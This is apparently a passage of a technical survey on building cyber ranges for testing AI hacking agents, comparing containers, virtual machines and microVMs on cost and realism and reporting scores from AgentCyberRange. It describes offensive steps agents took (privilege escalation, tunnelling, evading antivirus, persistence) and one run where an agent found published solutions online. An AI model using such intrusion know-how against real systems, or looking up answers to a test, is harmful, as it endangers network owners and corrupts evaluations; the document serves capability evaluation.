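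Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, show how much such faults can affect a score. Government AI institutes gave two agents ten attempts at each of 79 capture-the-flag tasks. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the environment in 40% of one agent's failures and 13% of the other's, although the agents could still have solved these tasks in another way. Both agents failed one task in all ten attempts. The environment could not look up the internet address of a file the task needed, although the researchers could open the file in an ordinary browser.

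Repeating trials doesn't correct for a fault in the network. Twenty failures in a row produce a narrow confidence interval close to zero, even if the agent failed because the network was broken. A script that logs in to every service before the agent starts would catch many such faults. *RangeFactory* repeats attempts that infrastructure problems interrupted and does not count the interrupted attempts as failures by the agent.

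The table lists measurements, except for the last row, which is a recommendation. The hardware differs so much that only the two rows from Chouliaras et al. are directly comparable.

| What ran | Source and year | Hardware | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten containers | Chouliaras et al., 2023 | A virtual server with 4 processors and 8 GB, or 16 and 32 GB | 16 seconds to start | 93 MB |
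| Ten small Linux virtual machines | Chouliaras et al., 2023 | The same | 77 seconds to start | 6,269 MB |
| One pod | Scarbrough, 2019 | Three nodes, each with 4 processors and 6 GB | A few seconds, or almost a minute when busy | Not given |
| A student's network of 21 services, in containers | Martucci and colleagues, 2025 | 40 cores, 755 GB | About 30 seconds to reset | About 2 GB if all fifty networks were running |
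| One Windows server | AWS, figures repeated in 2025 | Amazon's cloud, machine size not given | 242 seconds to launch, or 85 if prepared | Not given |
| GOAD's five Windows servers | Orange Cyberdefense | Any supported host | A few hours to build | 24 GB |

### How many copies fit on one server

Containers and virtual machines differ more in memory use than in start time. In 2020, Karagiannis and colleagues ran WebGoat, a deliberately vulnerable web application, on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. Ten containers used 398 megabytes in total, while WebGoat in virtual machines used 12 gigabytes. According to the paper, the overhead of Windows virtual machines is hard to reduce when a network needs many of them.

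The most detailed figures for large numbers of virtual machines come from research on computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. *OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran 128 Linux desktops on one server with 768 gigabytes of memory. Each desktop was a virtual machine inside a Docker container limited to 6 gigabytes.

Running 128 desktops cost about $300 a day when each had its own small server, and about $30 when 64 shared each large server. A small server needs enough processor power for its one desktop's busiest moment, but desktops that share a large server are rarely all busy at once. Memory then becomes the limit, and it is cheaper than processor power. This tenfold saving is larger than many of the differences between containers and virtual machines, so an evaluator who rents a separate cloud server for each simulated computer may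 blame virtual machines for a cost that comes mostly from putting too few of them on each server.

Qin and colleagues found that packing 128 virtual machines onto one server exceeds several of Linux's default limits, such as the limit on open files, and that some of the resulting failures are silent. Their software therefore raises the limits and does not start another machine when less than 10% of the server's memory is free.

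#### Sharing disks and memory

Each of the 128 desktops appeared to have a 24-gigabyte disk. Full copies would have taken 3.1 terabytes, but copy-on-write disks, which store only the blocks that each machine changes, took 366 gigabytes. Disk space is a weak argument against virtual machines if the builder uses copy-on-write. Making each disk also took 0.8 seconds instead of 30. At that rate, making disks one after another for a range of 20 computers would take 16 seconds instead of ten minutes.

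Virtual machines share memory less easily than containers do. Containers from the same image can use one copy of its files in the kernel's memory, but every virtual machine loads its own kernel and system files, even when others on the same host have loaded identical ones. Linux can search for identical blocks of memory in different virtual machines and keep a single copy until one of them changes it. The search takes processor time, and it saves less memory as the machines diverge, so an evaluator who relies on it may run out of memory in the middle of a test.

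*TClone* (2026) instead copies a running desktop by letting the copy share the original's memory and files from the beginning, and stores only what changes afterwards. This suits tests in which an evaluator wants to try several continuations of an attack from the same point.

Virtual machines also work in large numbers. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained agents on 2,000 of them at once, resetting each one from a snapshot after every attempt, and the virtual machines did not delay training. *CUA-Master* (2026) ran more than 2,000 across Linux, Windows and macOS. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) had nearly 100,000 virtual processors for tens of thousands of desktops. However, these projects used only one machine per attempt, and a company network needs many for each attempt.

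### The cost of one run

The cost of a run is the server time it uses plus what the model charges for its tokens, the pieces of text that it reads and writes:

cost per run = (setup time + run time + reset time) × server price per hour ÷ range copies per server + token cost

The example applies this to a network of 20 computers built in three ways. The server has 96 processor cores and 768 gigabytes of memory. Qin and colleagues put its rental cost at $0.78 per desktop per day with 128 desktops, or $4.16 an hour for the whole server, at November 2025 prices. The example assumes that 10% of the memory stays free, virtual machines share no memory, the server is always full, and Windows costs nothing.

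The run time and token cost come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on it took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026). The model's median run cost $168 in tokens, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| | Containers | Linux virtual machines | Mostly Windows | Basis |
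|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 20 Linux | 20 Linux | 16 Windows, 4 Linux | Assumed |
| Memory per computer | 0.2 GB | 2 GB | 5 GB for Windows, 2 GB for Linux | Assumed |
| Memory per range | 4 GB | 40 GB | 88 GB | Calculated |
| Range copies per server | 38 | 17 | 7 | Calculated |
| Starting and waiting | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | Assumed |
| Agent's run | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours | Assumed, close to Zero Energy's fastest run |
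| Reset | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | Assumed |
| Server cost per run | $0.55 | $1.25 | $3.17 | Calculated |
| Token cost per run | $168 | $168 | $168 | Zero Energy's median, all counted as tokens |
| **Total** | **$168.55** | **$169.25** | **$171.17** | Calculated |

The memory figure for a container is about twice the average on Karlstad University's range, and the figure for a Windows machine is close to what GOAD needs. The server has enough memory for 172 copies of the container range, but its processors would probably reach their limit first. Scarbrough's busy cluster ran eight pods per virtual processor. At that ratio, this server would hold 768 containers, or 38 ranges.

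The figure for Linux virtual machines is the least certain. It is based on fitting seventeen ranges, or 340 machines, on one server, far more than the 128 desktops that Qin and colleagues ran on the same kind of server. 340 is plausible because most machines in a range sit idle while the agent works on one or two of them. If a server could hold only 128 machines, it would fit six ranges, and each run would use $3.55 of server time.

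On these assumptions, server time costs nearly six times as much for a mostly Windows network as for containers, but the whole run costs only 1.6% more. Fifty runs would use $8,400 of tokens, plus $28 of server time with containers or $159 with the mostly Windows network. Even if the server cost twice as much, the difference would be about $5 a run.

Starting and resetting matter even less in a run this long. They take 20 minutes of the 5 hours and 20 minutes that the Windows network occupies its share of the server. AWS's faster launch would save less than three minutes.

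### When containers are much cheaper

Tokens do not always cost this much. Faisal puts the fastest Zero Energy run at about $50, and an evaluator who runs a small model on existing hardware may pay far less. Many tests are also shorter, such as those in *RangeFactory*, which stop after an hour or 300 turns. The next table varies the token cost and run length and keeps the other assumptions. The ten-cent figure in the last row is an assumption.

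| Type of run | Containers | Linux virtual machines | Mostly Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, $168 of tokens | $168.55 | $169.25 | $171.17 |
| 5 hours, $50 of tokens | $50.55 | $51.25 | $53.17 |
| 1 hour, $0.10 of tokens | $0.21 | $0.37 | $0.89 |

With the small model, a Windows run costs about four times as much as a container run, but a thousand Windows runs would still cost only about $890, compared with about $210 for containers. The difference might matter to a university course, but it would be unlikely to determine how a government designs its test.

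Training an agent takes far more runs than testing one. One training run in *CUA-Gym* used 192 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, for about five days, which would cost about $46,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Its 2,000 virtual machines would cost about $7,800 over the same period at Qin and colleagues' price. If each of those machines were replaced by a network of 20 computers, at the densities in the worked example, the servers would cost about $26,000 with containers, $59,000 with Linux virtual machines and $143,000 with mostly Windows networks. The total for GPUs and servers would then be more than twice as high with mostly Windows networks as with containers.

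The agent's success rate also affects the cost of testing. Seah and colleagues found that failed attempts typically took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones. With one standard prompt, failures averaged 133 messages and successes 28. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time therefore spends most of its time and tokens on failures, and a cost estimate based only on successful runs would be far too low. Limits on each attempt keep the cost predictable. Liu and colleagues allow 500 rounds, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* sets a limit of about eight hours, and AISI has allowed 100 million tokens. A lower limit saves money but can stop a slow attempt that would have succeeded.

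#### Short deadlines

Density also determines how soon the results are ready. On one server, 50 runs of five hours each take two batches with containers (about 10 hours), three with Linux virtual machines (about 15 hours) and eight with the mostly Windows network (about 43 hours).

An evaluator who rents servers can avoid the wait by renting more of them, since eight servers for 5 hours and 20 minutes cost the same $178 as one server for 43 hours. AISI runs its ranges on powerful physical servers, and an organisation that owns its machines can't add more for just a week when a new model arrives. For that organisation, containers mainly save time. The model's provider may also limit how many requests it accepts at once, in which case fitting more ranges on each server would not finish the trials any sooner.

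### Windows licences

GOAD's free trial copies of Windows last 180 days. Restoring a snapshot doesn't extend the trial unless the range's clocks are also kept set back, which interferes with software that checks the time against an outside source. An evaluator who compares models over a year therefore has to rebuild the machines or buy licences. Rebuilding takes a few hours of computer time, but a newer Windows image may include security updates that close one of the planned routes. The evaluator then can't tell whether a lower score comes from the model or the update. An organisation that tests models regularly also has to check that the trial's terms allow this use.

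If paid licences doubled the server's hourly price, the server time for a Windows run in the example would cost $6.34 instead of $3.17. The extra $3.17 is small beside $168 of tokens, but it would add another $143,000 to the training example.

### The labour of building a range

The formula leaves out the cost of the labour to build the network. Experts spent five months on Zero Energy, according to Faisal. If one person had done this at an assumed cost of $10,000 a month, the labour would have cost $50,000. Over 50 runs, that is $1,000 a run, six times the cost of the tokens. The labour cost per run would fall to the token cost after about 300 runs, or more if several people did the work.

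Much of the labour of building a test network is the same with containers as with virtual machines. Somebody has to decide what the simulated company does, who works there, which documents lie on which server, and how one discovery leads to the next. The choice of host affects the technical work, which Maggioni and Galletta (2024), in *A Comparison of Hosting Techniques for Online Cybersecurity Competitions*, divide into initial setup and the packaging, deployment, configuration and updating of the vulnerable services. They compare plain servers, containers, Proxmox and more automated systems such as Kubernetes, and find that systems that automate deployment are best for organisers without earlier experience. Containers are easier to change, since a designer can edit one line of a configuration file and rebuild the image, whereas changing a Windows template usually means starting the machine,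 altering it and saving it again.

Automation can reduce the work of preparing both containers and virtual machines. *CUA-Master* starts with a set of virtual machines prepared by hand, then uses a program to create variants by removing applications and rearranging the desktop. A range builder could similarly vary names, passwords and decoys. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (January 2026) describes ARCeR, in which several AI agents turn a written description into a working range. The survey concludes that such systems speed up construction but do not replace an expert's design of the scenario. AI models have improved a good deal since then, so they may now be able to do more of the design.

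Using a network that someone else has built saves labour, but its solution may be public. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested agents on Dante, a commercial practice network with 15 machines and 27 flags. The researchers discarded one run, which had reached 19 flags, because the agent had found published solutions online.

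## MicroVMs, nested virtualization and mixed networks

An ordinary container shares its host's kernel, and a full virtual machine needs a lot of memory. Several designs fall between the two. Cloud companies developed many of them to keep customers' programs apart on shared servers, so they protect the physical host well but don't always imitate a company server convincingly. A range builder can also mix containers and full virtual machines in one network.

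### System containers and gVisor

A system container starts a service manager and runs many services, as a real server does. LXC containers work this way, and Sysbox, a free add-on, lets Docker containers do the same. Sysbox also turns on user namespaces and lets a container run its own copy of Docker without privileged mode. A designer could therefore plant the Docker-group mistake on such a target, and an agent that exploited it would become root in the container but not on the physical host. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, ran its agents in Sysbox containers on virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

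A system container restores most of what an ordinary container lacks, but it still can't run Windows or a kernel of its own.

gVisor keeps the ordinary container and puts a substitute kernel between it and the host. This substitute runs in user space, meaning that it is a program like any other, as *Mewz* (2024) explains. According to *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025), one part of gVisor, the Sentry, answers most of the container's system calls itself, and another, the Gofer, passes requests for files to the host. The host's kernel still handles some calls, so the isolation is weaker than a virtual machine's.

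gVisor makes a poor target for kernel exploits. The Sentry imitates Linux with different code, so it doesn't have Linux's flaws, and an exploit for Dirty Pipe would fail however old the server is supposed to be. The start-up log inside the container also identifies gVisor by name. Intercepting every system call takes time, too. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, report 220 milliseconds for a web-server test under gVisor and 15 under Docker, although they work for Edera, which sells a competing product.

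gVisor is more useful on the attacker machine, where the agent only needs to run its tools. But by default it doesn't let network scanners build their own packets, so the evaluator has to enable this.

### MicroVMs

AWS built Firecracker to run customers' short programs in its Lambda service and released it as open-source software in November 2018, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). Firecracker uses KVM, as QEMU does, but gives the guest far fewer devices. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* lists a network card, a disk and a keyboard whose only button resets the machine. Firecracker doesn't emulate a graphics card or a BIOS, the firmware that normally starts a computer.

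Firecracker's 2018 announcement gives a start time of under 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead of under 5 megabytes per microVM. According to Firecracker's specification, the start time runs from the start command to the moment the guest's first program begins, with a kernel tuned for the purpose, so it excludes the time a web server inside would take to start. The memory overhead covers Firecracker itself but not the guest's kernel and programs.

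In 2025 Moore and Zenla measured how long a container takes to start, including any virtual machine around it. Docker took 0.57 seconds, gVisor 0.68 and Firecracker 2.4. At these rates, starting 20 computers one after another would take 11 seconds with Docker and 48 with Firecracker, a negligible difference before a five-hour run.

Restoring a microVM from a snapshot is much faster than booting it. *Nanvix* (2026), which presents a rival design, measured the time until a tiny web program answered its first request, and its figures imply roughly 40 to 70 milliseconds for a restored microVM. In the paper's replay of real cloud traffic, Firecracker's peak memory use was about 2,200 megabytes with fresh boots and 382 with restored snapshots. Every microVM ran the same program from the same snapshot, which is the most favourable case. A range's web server and database would need separate snapshots,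 though several copies of the range could share them.

#### MicroVMs as targets

The main advantage over a container is that every Linux target has its own kernel. A designer could rebuild the invented company, in which only the file server is vulnerable to Dirty Pipe, by giving each of its three servers a different kernel. Moore and Zenla examined seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024, including Dirty Pipe, and concluded that a separate kernel under a hypervisor prevents all of them from reaching the host.

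But Firecracker boots only fairly recent Linux kernels compiled with certain options. A designer who wants the exact kernel of a neglected company server may have to recompile it, and Wang and colleagues found that a different build setting alone can break an exploit. Tests on Firecracker also cannot include flaws in the drivers for graphics cards and other devices it does not provide.

According to AWS, the reboot command shuts a microVM down instead of restarting it. An agent that reboots a target to check whether its hidden program survives would lose access to the machine unless the evaluator's software starts it again.

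Firecracker doesn't run Windows. The cloud company Northflank says that Cloud Hypervisor, a similar program, does. A Windows workstation would still need several gigabytes of memory, because a smaller hypervisor doesn't reduce the memory that Windows itself uses.

#### Kata Containers and Hyper-V isolation

Kata Containers runs a container inside a small virtual machine. The designer keeps the images and tools of an ordinary container range, but each container (or pod, under Kubernetes) gets its own Linux kernel. Moore and Zenla measured a start time of 1.9 seconds for Kata. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) attributes Kata's slow start to setting up namespaces as well as booting a virtual machine.

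Kata does more to contain an agent than to make its targets realistic. It supplies the kernel itself and normally uses the same one for every container, so a designer who wants an old kernel on one server has to replace Kata's kernel for that server. Each target also still runs from a container image, with a single service and few of the jobs and settings of a full server.

Hyper-V isolation likewise gives each Windows container its own kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw gains control of only one small virtual machine. These containers suit a Windows web server on which the agent has to escalate its privileges, but not an employee's workstation, which needs a desktop and domain membership. On a rented cloud server, Hyper-V isolation usually requires nested virtualization.

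### Virtual machines inside a rented server

A modern hypervisor relies on processor features to create and control guests: VT-x on Intel processors and AMD-V on AMD processors. An ordinary cloud server is itself a virtual machine and normally lacks these features, so QEMU has to imitate a processor in software there, which is far slower. With nested virtualization, the cloud provider's hypervisor passes these features to the rented server.

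In Google Cloud's numbering, level 0 is the physical host with its hypervisor, level 1 is the rented virtual machine, and level 2 is a virtual machine inside that. A range of 20 virtual machines could run at level 2 on a single rented server.

Most of a level-2 machine's instructions still run directly on the processor. When an instruction requires a hypervisor, control passes to level 0, which forwards the request to level 1, and level 1 may need level 0 again to complete it. Reading from a disk or sending a packet can trigger this process several times. Google Cloud warns of a slowdown of 10% or more for programs that mainly compute, and possibly a larger one for programs that mainly use the disk or network.

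This has little effect on an agent that spends most of its time waiting for the model's next command. But a domain controller may take longer to become ready, and a kernel exploit that depends on precise timing may succeed more or less often than on an ordinary server.

#### What the clouds allow in 2026

AWS long restricted virtual machines of this kind to bare-metal servers. According to AWS re:Post, it introduced nested virtualization on ordinary servers in February 2026, starting with three Intel server families. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances* (2026) says customers had long wanted it. AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* now lists 18 server types. AWS supports KVM and Hyper-V as level 1 hypervisors and charges nothing extra, but advises customers who need high speed to consider bare metal.

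For nested virtualization, Google Cloud supports only KVM at level 1, so Windows containers with Hyper-V isolation can't run on its ordinary servers. It doesn't offer nested virtualization on ARM processors, E2 servers or any AMD servers except one family. Customers must also bring their own licences for Windows at level 2. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) ran Windows 11 under KVM on rented Azure machines, so nested virtualization was already possible on Azure.

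When a customer turns on nested virtualization for a Windows server, AWS disables the feature that Credential Guard depends on, which could change the result of an intrusion test. Credential Guard uses virtualization to keep password hashes and tickets where even an administrator can't read them. Without it, an agent that takes over the server could steal logins more easily than on a well-protected company computer. A Windows workstation at level 2 has a related problem, because Credential Guard needs the level-1 hypervisor to pass the processor's features down another layer.

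Bare metal avoids the slowdown, but Moore and Zenla put its price at more than $4 an hour in early 2025, compared with less than a cent for AWS's smallest ordinary server. That price is for a whole machine, though, and the large server in the earlier cost example also cost about $4 an hour. An evaluator with enough ranges to fill a large server therefore saves little by renting ordinary ones.

### Virtual machines packaged as containers

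Some AI tests put a full virtual machine inside a Docker container. The container holds QEMU and its settings, and QEMU uses the host's KVM. If Docker runs directly on a physical server, there is only one hypervisor, so this isn't nested virtualization and the guest runs at its usual speed. If Docker runs on a rented virtual machine, that machine has to support nesting.

The arrangement lets evaluators start and delete virtual machines with the same commands they use for containers. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tests whether attackers can manipulate AI agents. One of its environments is a Windows 11 virtual machine run this way, with Defender and Remote Desktop. Restoring it from a snapshot takes about 30 seconds.

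*MacAgentBench* (2026) packages macOS the same way. Copying its 52-gigabyte disk took about five minutes per container. With a copy-on-write disk, a container starts in under 30 seconds and adds only about 1 gigabyte. *OS-Wizard* (2026) gives each Linux desktop 8 gigabytes of memory, so running a virtual machine inside a container doesn't make it lightweight. These tests all use single desktops rather than networks, but they show that a target described as running in Docker may have run Windows or had its own kernel.

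KubeVirt also lets Kubernetes run virtual machines, so Linux containers and Windows virtual machines can share a cluster. De Salle (2023), in *Clustering hybrid cyber ranges for cybersecurity education purposes*, describes its four parts. One receives requests for virtual machines, another controls their creation and removal, and a third monitors them on each node. The fourth is a separate pod for each virtual machine, in which QEMU runs the guest.

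KubeVirt's usual network setting translates between the address the guest sees and the address of its pod. A domain controller publishes its own address so that other computers can find it, but with this setting it would publish one they can't reach. A range builder can avoid this by adding a network that connects the virtual machines directly.

### A mixed company network

A mixed range uses virtual machines only for the computers that need them. Dante, the commercial practice network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, includes eight Linux machines, five Windows machines and a firewall that runs FreeBSD, another operating system with its own kernel. A mixed version of Dante would need virtual machines for the Windows machines and the firewall, but could use containers for some or all of the Linux machines.

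The example below extends the earlier network of a web server, a database and a file server to 20 computers. It uses the same memory figures as the cost example.

| Computers | Host | Memory each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Linux services, including decoys | Containers | 0.2 GB | 2.4 GB |
| 2 domain controllers | Virtual machines | 5 GB | 10 GB |
| 6 Windows workstations | Virtual machines | 5 GB | 30 GB |
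| **All 20** | | | **42.4 GB** |

If the Linux services ran in 2-gigabyte virtual machines, the network would need 64 gigabytes of memory. A server with 768 gigabytes, a tenth of it kept free, would hold 10 copies of that network or 16 of the mixed one. By the earlier formula, server time for a five-hour run would cost $2.22 with Linux virtual machines and $1.39 with the mixed network. The $0.83 saving is again tiny next to the $168 cost of tokens.

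The agent's route can cross between containers and virtual machines. It breaks into the web server, which runs in a container, and finds the password of a domain account in a configuration file. With that password it queries a domain controller, which runs in a virtual machine, and learns which workstation an administrator uses. The programs involved exchange ordinary network packets and work the same way in a container or a virtual machine.

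#### Addresses and names

A container's virtual cable and a virtual machine's network card can connect to the same Linux bridge on one physical host. Docker assigns addresses without checking which ones the virtual machines use, so the designer has to reserve separate blocks of addresses to prevent duplicates. Docker's firewall rules may also drop packets to and from machines that Docker didn't create.

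Windows computers find their domain through the domain controller's name service, while containers use Docker's. The designer also has to direct the containers to the domain controller for name lookup and enter the containers' names there. Otherwise, a workstation can't find the file server by name, and the web server can't find the domain.

#### Starting and resetting

The Linux containers may be ready in seconds, long before the domain controllers accept logins. A container that looks up a domain account when it starts may then fail and exit. Evaluators can avoid this by starting the domain controllers first, waiting until a test login works, and then starting the workstations and containers. The range takes at least as long to start as its slowest virtual machine.

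Resetting a mixed network takes two methods, because Docker deletes and recreates containers while the hypervisor restores virtual machines from snapshots. Suppose the evaluator took a workstation's snapshot while an employee had a folder open on the file server. The restored workstation resumes that connection, but the new file-server container has no record of it. If the workstation doesn't reconnect by itself, the agent loses a clue the designer meant it to find.

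Containers use the physical host's clock, so a domain controller restored from a snapshot with an old clock may reject their Kerberos logins. Passwords and keys in a container image must also match those in the snapshot's directory, so a designer who changes them in one has to rebuild the other.

Most of these problems disappear if the designer puts all the Linux containers inside one additional virtual machine. A single set of snapshots then covers the whole network, including the containers' open connections and their shared kernel. The arrangement doesn't require nested virtualization, because containers don't use the processor's virtualization features. An agent that exploits the shared kernel gains control of all 12 Linux services at once, but it doesn't reach the evaluator's server. The virtual machine needs a network card for each subnetwork, and the virtual switches must accept traffic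 from several containers through one card.

#### Signs that tell the hosts apart

An agent can often tell containers from virtual machines. QEMU network cards have MAC addresses that begin with 52:54:00 unless the designer changes them, and other computers on the same subnetwork can see them. Response times may also differ. In *Nanvix*, a typical request to an ordinary process took 0.12 milliseconds, compared with 0.24 milliseconds for a request to a program in a Firecracker microVM.

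If every Windows computer is a virtual machine and every Linux computer is a container, these signs reveal little, because a scan shows the operating system anyway. They reveal more if only one Linux server is a virtual machine, so that it can run a vulnerable kernel. The agent may notice that this server differs from the other 11 and guess that it is important. The designer can hide the difference by making a few decoys virtual machines too.

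#### Existing mixed ranges

De Salle built a mixed range for students from four small Intel computers and a Raspberry Pi, for about €680. In one exercise, the student has to find a password on one computer, use it to get a key from a second, and log in to a third. The exercise took an average of 12.2 seconds to start with containers alone, and 81.9 seconds with a virtual machine in place of one container. The virtual machine imitated an ARM computer, apparently on an Intel processor, which requires software emulation, so an ordinary virtual machine would add less delay.

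Students reached De Salle's range from outside the cluster, where all the computers shared one address and differed only in their port numbers. De Salle had to tell them which port belonged to which computer, so they couldn't practise scanning a network. People testing an AI can avoid this problem by placing the attacker machine inside the cluster, where every pod has its own address.

Commercial ranges also mix virtual machines and containers. The newest product from DIATEAM (2026), a maker of cyber ranges, uses Proxmox for virtual machines and LXC containers, along with Docker.

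Published AI intrusion tests don't appear to use mixed target networks. *ExploitGym* uses both containers and virtual machines, but for separate tasks. Liu and colleagues use only containers, although their server had 247 gigabytes of memory, enough for five copies of the mixed network in the example. The extra work of joining containers to virtual machines may be part of the reason, since tools such as Inspect have separate plugins for each.

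### The designs compared

The start times come from different hardware and measure different things, so only those from Moore and Zenla are directly comparable.

| Design | Own kernel | Windows targets | Start time | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux container | No | No | 0.57 seconds (Moore and Zenla) | Highest |
| System container | No | No | Longer than an ordinary container, because more services start | High |
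| gVisor | A substitute that isn't Linux | No | 0.68 seconds (Moore and Zenla) | High |
| Kata Containers | Yes, normally the same Linux kernel for all | No | 1.9 seconds (Moore and Zenla) | Medium: a kernel for each container or pod |
| Firecracker microVM | Yes, fairly recent Linux | No | Up to 125 milliseconds to the first program, 2.4 seconds for a whole container (Moore and Zenla) | Medium: up to 5 MB of overhead plus the guest's memory |
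| Windows container with Hyper-V isolation | Yes, Windows | Yes, but not as domain members | Depends on the Windows image and host | Lower than Windows containers that share a kernel |
| Full virtual machine in a container or under KubeVirt | Yes | Yes | About 30 seconds to restore Windows 11 (*DTap*) | Low: the same memory as any full virtual machine |
| Mixed range | Only the virtual machines | Yes | That of its slowest virtual machine | About 42 GB for the 20 computers in the example |

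## AI results obtained on container networks

Most hacking benchmarks that run on containers give an AI agent one vulnerable program or website to attack, but *AgentCyberRange*, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, gives it whole networks. All of these tests use ordinary Docker containers.

### The networks in AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange* has eight company networks with 156 computers in total, all of which ran as containers on one server and shared its Linux kernel. The smallest network has 15 computers on three subnetworks, and the largest has 23 on six. Six security specialists, each with more than five years' experience, helped build *AgentCyberRange*.

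In the smallest network, the agent can reach a blogging platform from outside and take it over by exploiting a weak password. From there it can reach the company's wiki, which has a known flaw and contains a login for GitLab, where the company keeps its source code. The code reveals a back door in a file manager. On the intended route, the agent then takes over a build server before using the back door. The other ten computers are decoys.

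The table gives the number of networks for which Liu and colleagues list each of their twelve techniques. The entries in the last column follow from how containers work.

| Technique | Networks (of 8) | In a Linux container |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement | 8 | Works between Linux computers |
| Privilege escalation | 5 | Works through faulty programs and settings, but not kernel flaws |
| Searching files and settings | 5 | Works |
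| Reaching one service through another | 4 | Works |
| Evading defences | 4 | Partial: the defences are simpler than commercial products |
| Finding passwords and keys | 2 | Works for files, but there are no Windows logins in memory |
| Exploring the internal network | 2 | Works |
| Abusing databases | 2 | Works |
| Getting into source code or build systems | 2 | Works |
| Reusing passwords and keys | 1 | Works |
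| Using shared folders to reach other computers | 1 | Works with Linux file-sharing software |
| Keeping access after a restart | 1 | Partial: there are few start-up services to change |

These counts are probably too low, because one agent reused both a password and a key on a network for which the list includes no reuse.

To test whether an agent can keep its access, Liu and colleagues restart some computers during the attempt. A restarted container keeps its changed files but loses its running programs. The agent therefore has to leave a way back in, such as a login key, in the files.

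Some networks have antivirus software that blocks common attack programs, and some have honeypots, which are fake services set up only to reveal intruders. In some, an AI agent defends the network by reacting to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. The file manager in the smallest network has a monitoring program that quarantines suspicious files, watches running programs and outgoing connections, and can stop any it flags as malicious. Containers can have some endpoint protection because a program can monitor files and processes without access to the kernel.

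### Scores on the eight networks

Liu and colleagues tested each agent with three levels of help. With no hints, the agent received only the entry addresses. A map added the subnetworks and the computers that connected them, and full hints also included specific flaws, misconfigurations or places where passwords had leaked. Each attempt ended after 500 steps or two hours.

The table shows the average share of targets captured over three attempts. "Best of three" counts a target if the agent captured it in at least one attempt.

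| Model | No hints | No hints, best of three | Map | Full hints | Full hints, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 43.9% | 32.5% | 46.3% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 22.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% | 41.5% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% | 19.5% | 13.0% | 17.9% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 19.5% | 10.6% | 16.2% | 34.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 19.5% | 10.6% | 14.7% | 26.8% |
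| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7% | 12.2% | 6.5% | 13.0% | 22.0% |

GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 attempts, and Liu and colleagues left those attempts out of its scores.

GPT-5.5's score of 31.7% is 13 out of 41, as all the single-attempt scores are multiples of 1/41. That denominator is close to the 43 computers on the intended routes, so the score measures progress along those routes and leaves out the decoys. It is not the share of all 156 computers that GPT-5.5 captured.

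Results on the 41 targets are also not independent, because an agent that never gets past a network's entry point misses every target behind it. In some networks the best agents captured nearly every target, and in others they got no further than the entry point. Adding or removing one network could therefore change a model's score considerably.

The two-hour time limit probably lowered some of the scores. Without hints, GLM-5.1's attempts averaged 111 minutes and Kimi-2.6's averaged 104, so many must have come close to the limit. GPT-5.5's attempts averaged 85 minutes. Part of its lead may come from faster responses, although it also captured far more in the time it used.

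Newer models would probably do better than the version of GPT-5.5 in the test, which dates from April 2026. On *ExploitGym*, most of whose targets also run in containers, GPT-5.5 exploited 13% of the flaws in the May results, and OpenAI reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The limits and software around the models may have differed between the two results, but a gap that large makes 31.7% a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

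### Where the attacks succeeded and stalled

On a network of 21 computers, GPT-5.5 took over a reporting application and became root through a database service on the same computer. The database contained an administrator's password for a website on another subnetwork. GPT-5.5 set up a tunnel, logged in to the website and became root there too, using a faulty setuid program and a reused key. It then reached a third application from the website's server and read protected files, but did not find the login it needed for the last target.

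This attack would have worked in much the same way on virtual machines, because neither route to root used a kernel flaw.

GPT-5.5 was less consistent than this one attack suggests. In one attempt it used a ready-made attack tool and failed to break into a message server, but in another it wrote its own exploit and succeeded. When antivirus software deleted a program an agent had planted, the agent could alter the program and quickly regain access. Agents also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs.

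Without hints, no agent completed the route from the wiki to the source code. The agents broke into the wiki's server but did not search the wiki systematically for passwords and information about other systems. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are weak at gathering information and connecting one discovery to the next.

The instructions may have contributed to this failure. The published prompt tells agents that capturing many computers usually scores better than getting root on one, and that they should "keep moving", which gives them a reason to leave the wiki quickly. The prompt also encourages agents to work aggressively and doesn't tell them to avoid detection, so the alarms they set off are weak evidence that they can't be stealthy. Changing the prompt and repeating the attempts on the same networks would be an easy way to test both explanations.

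### Whether container networks have to be flat and small

*AgentCyberRange* does not use the flat layouts that Ghanem criticised, and 113 of its 156 computers are decoys. The route through the wiki is also the kind of coherent trail that he found missing from automatically generated ranges.

The results also suggest that the networks test exploration, as Ghanem wanted. Agents spent many steps on computers with no useful weakness. Giving them a map of the network barely changed most models' scores and lowered Claude Opus 4.7's, while giving them information about specific flaws raised every model's score. The agents' main difficulty was therefore deciding which reachable computer was worth attacking, rather than learning how the subnetworks were connected.

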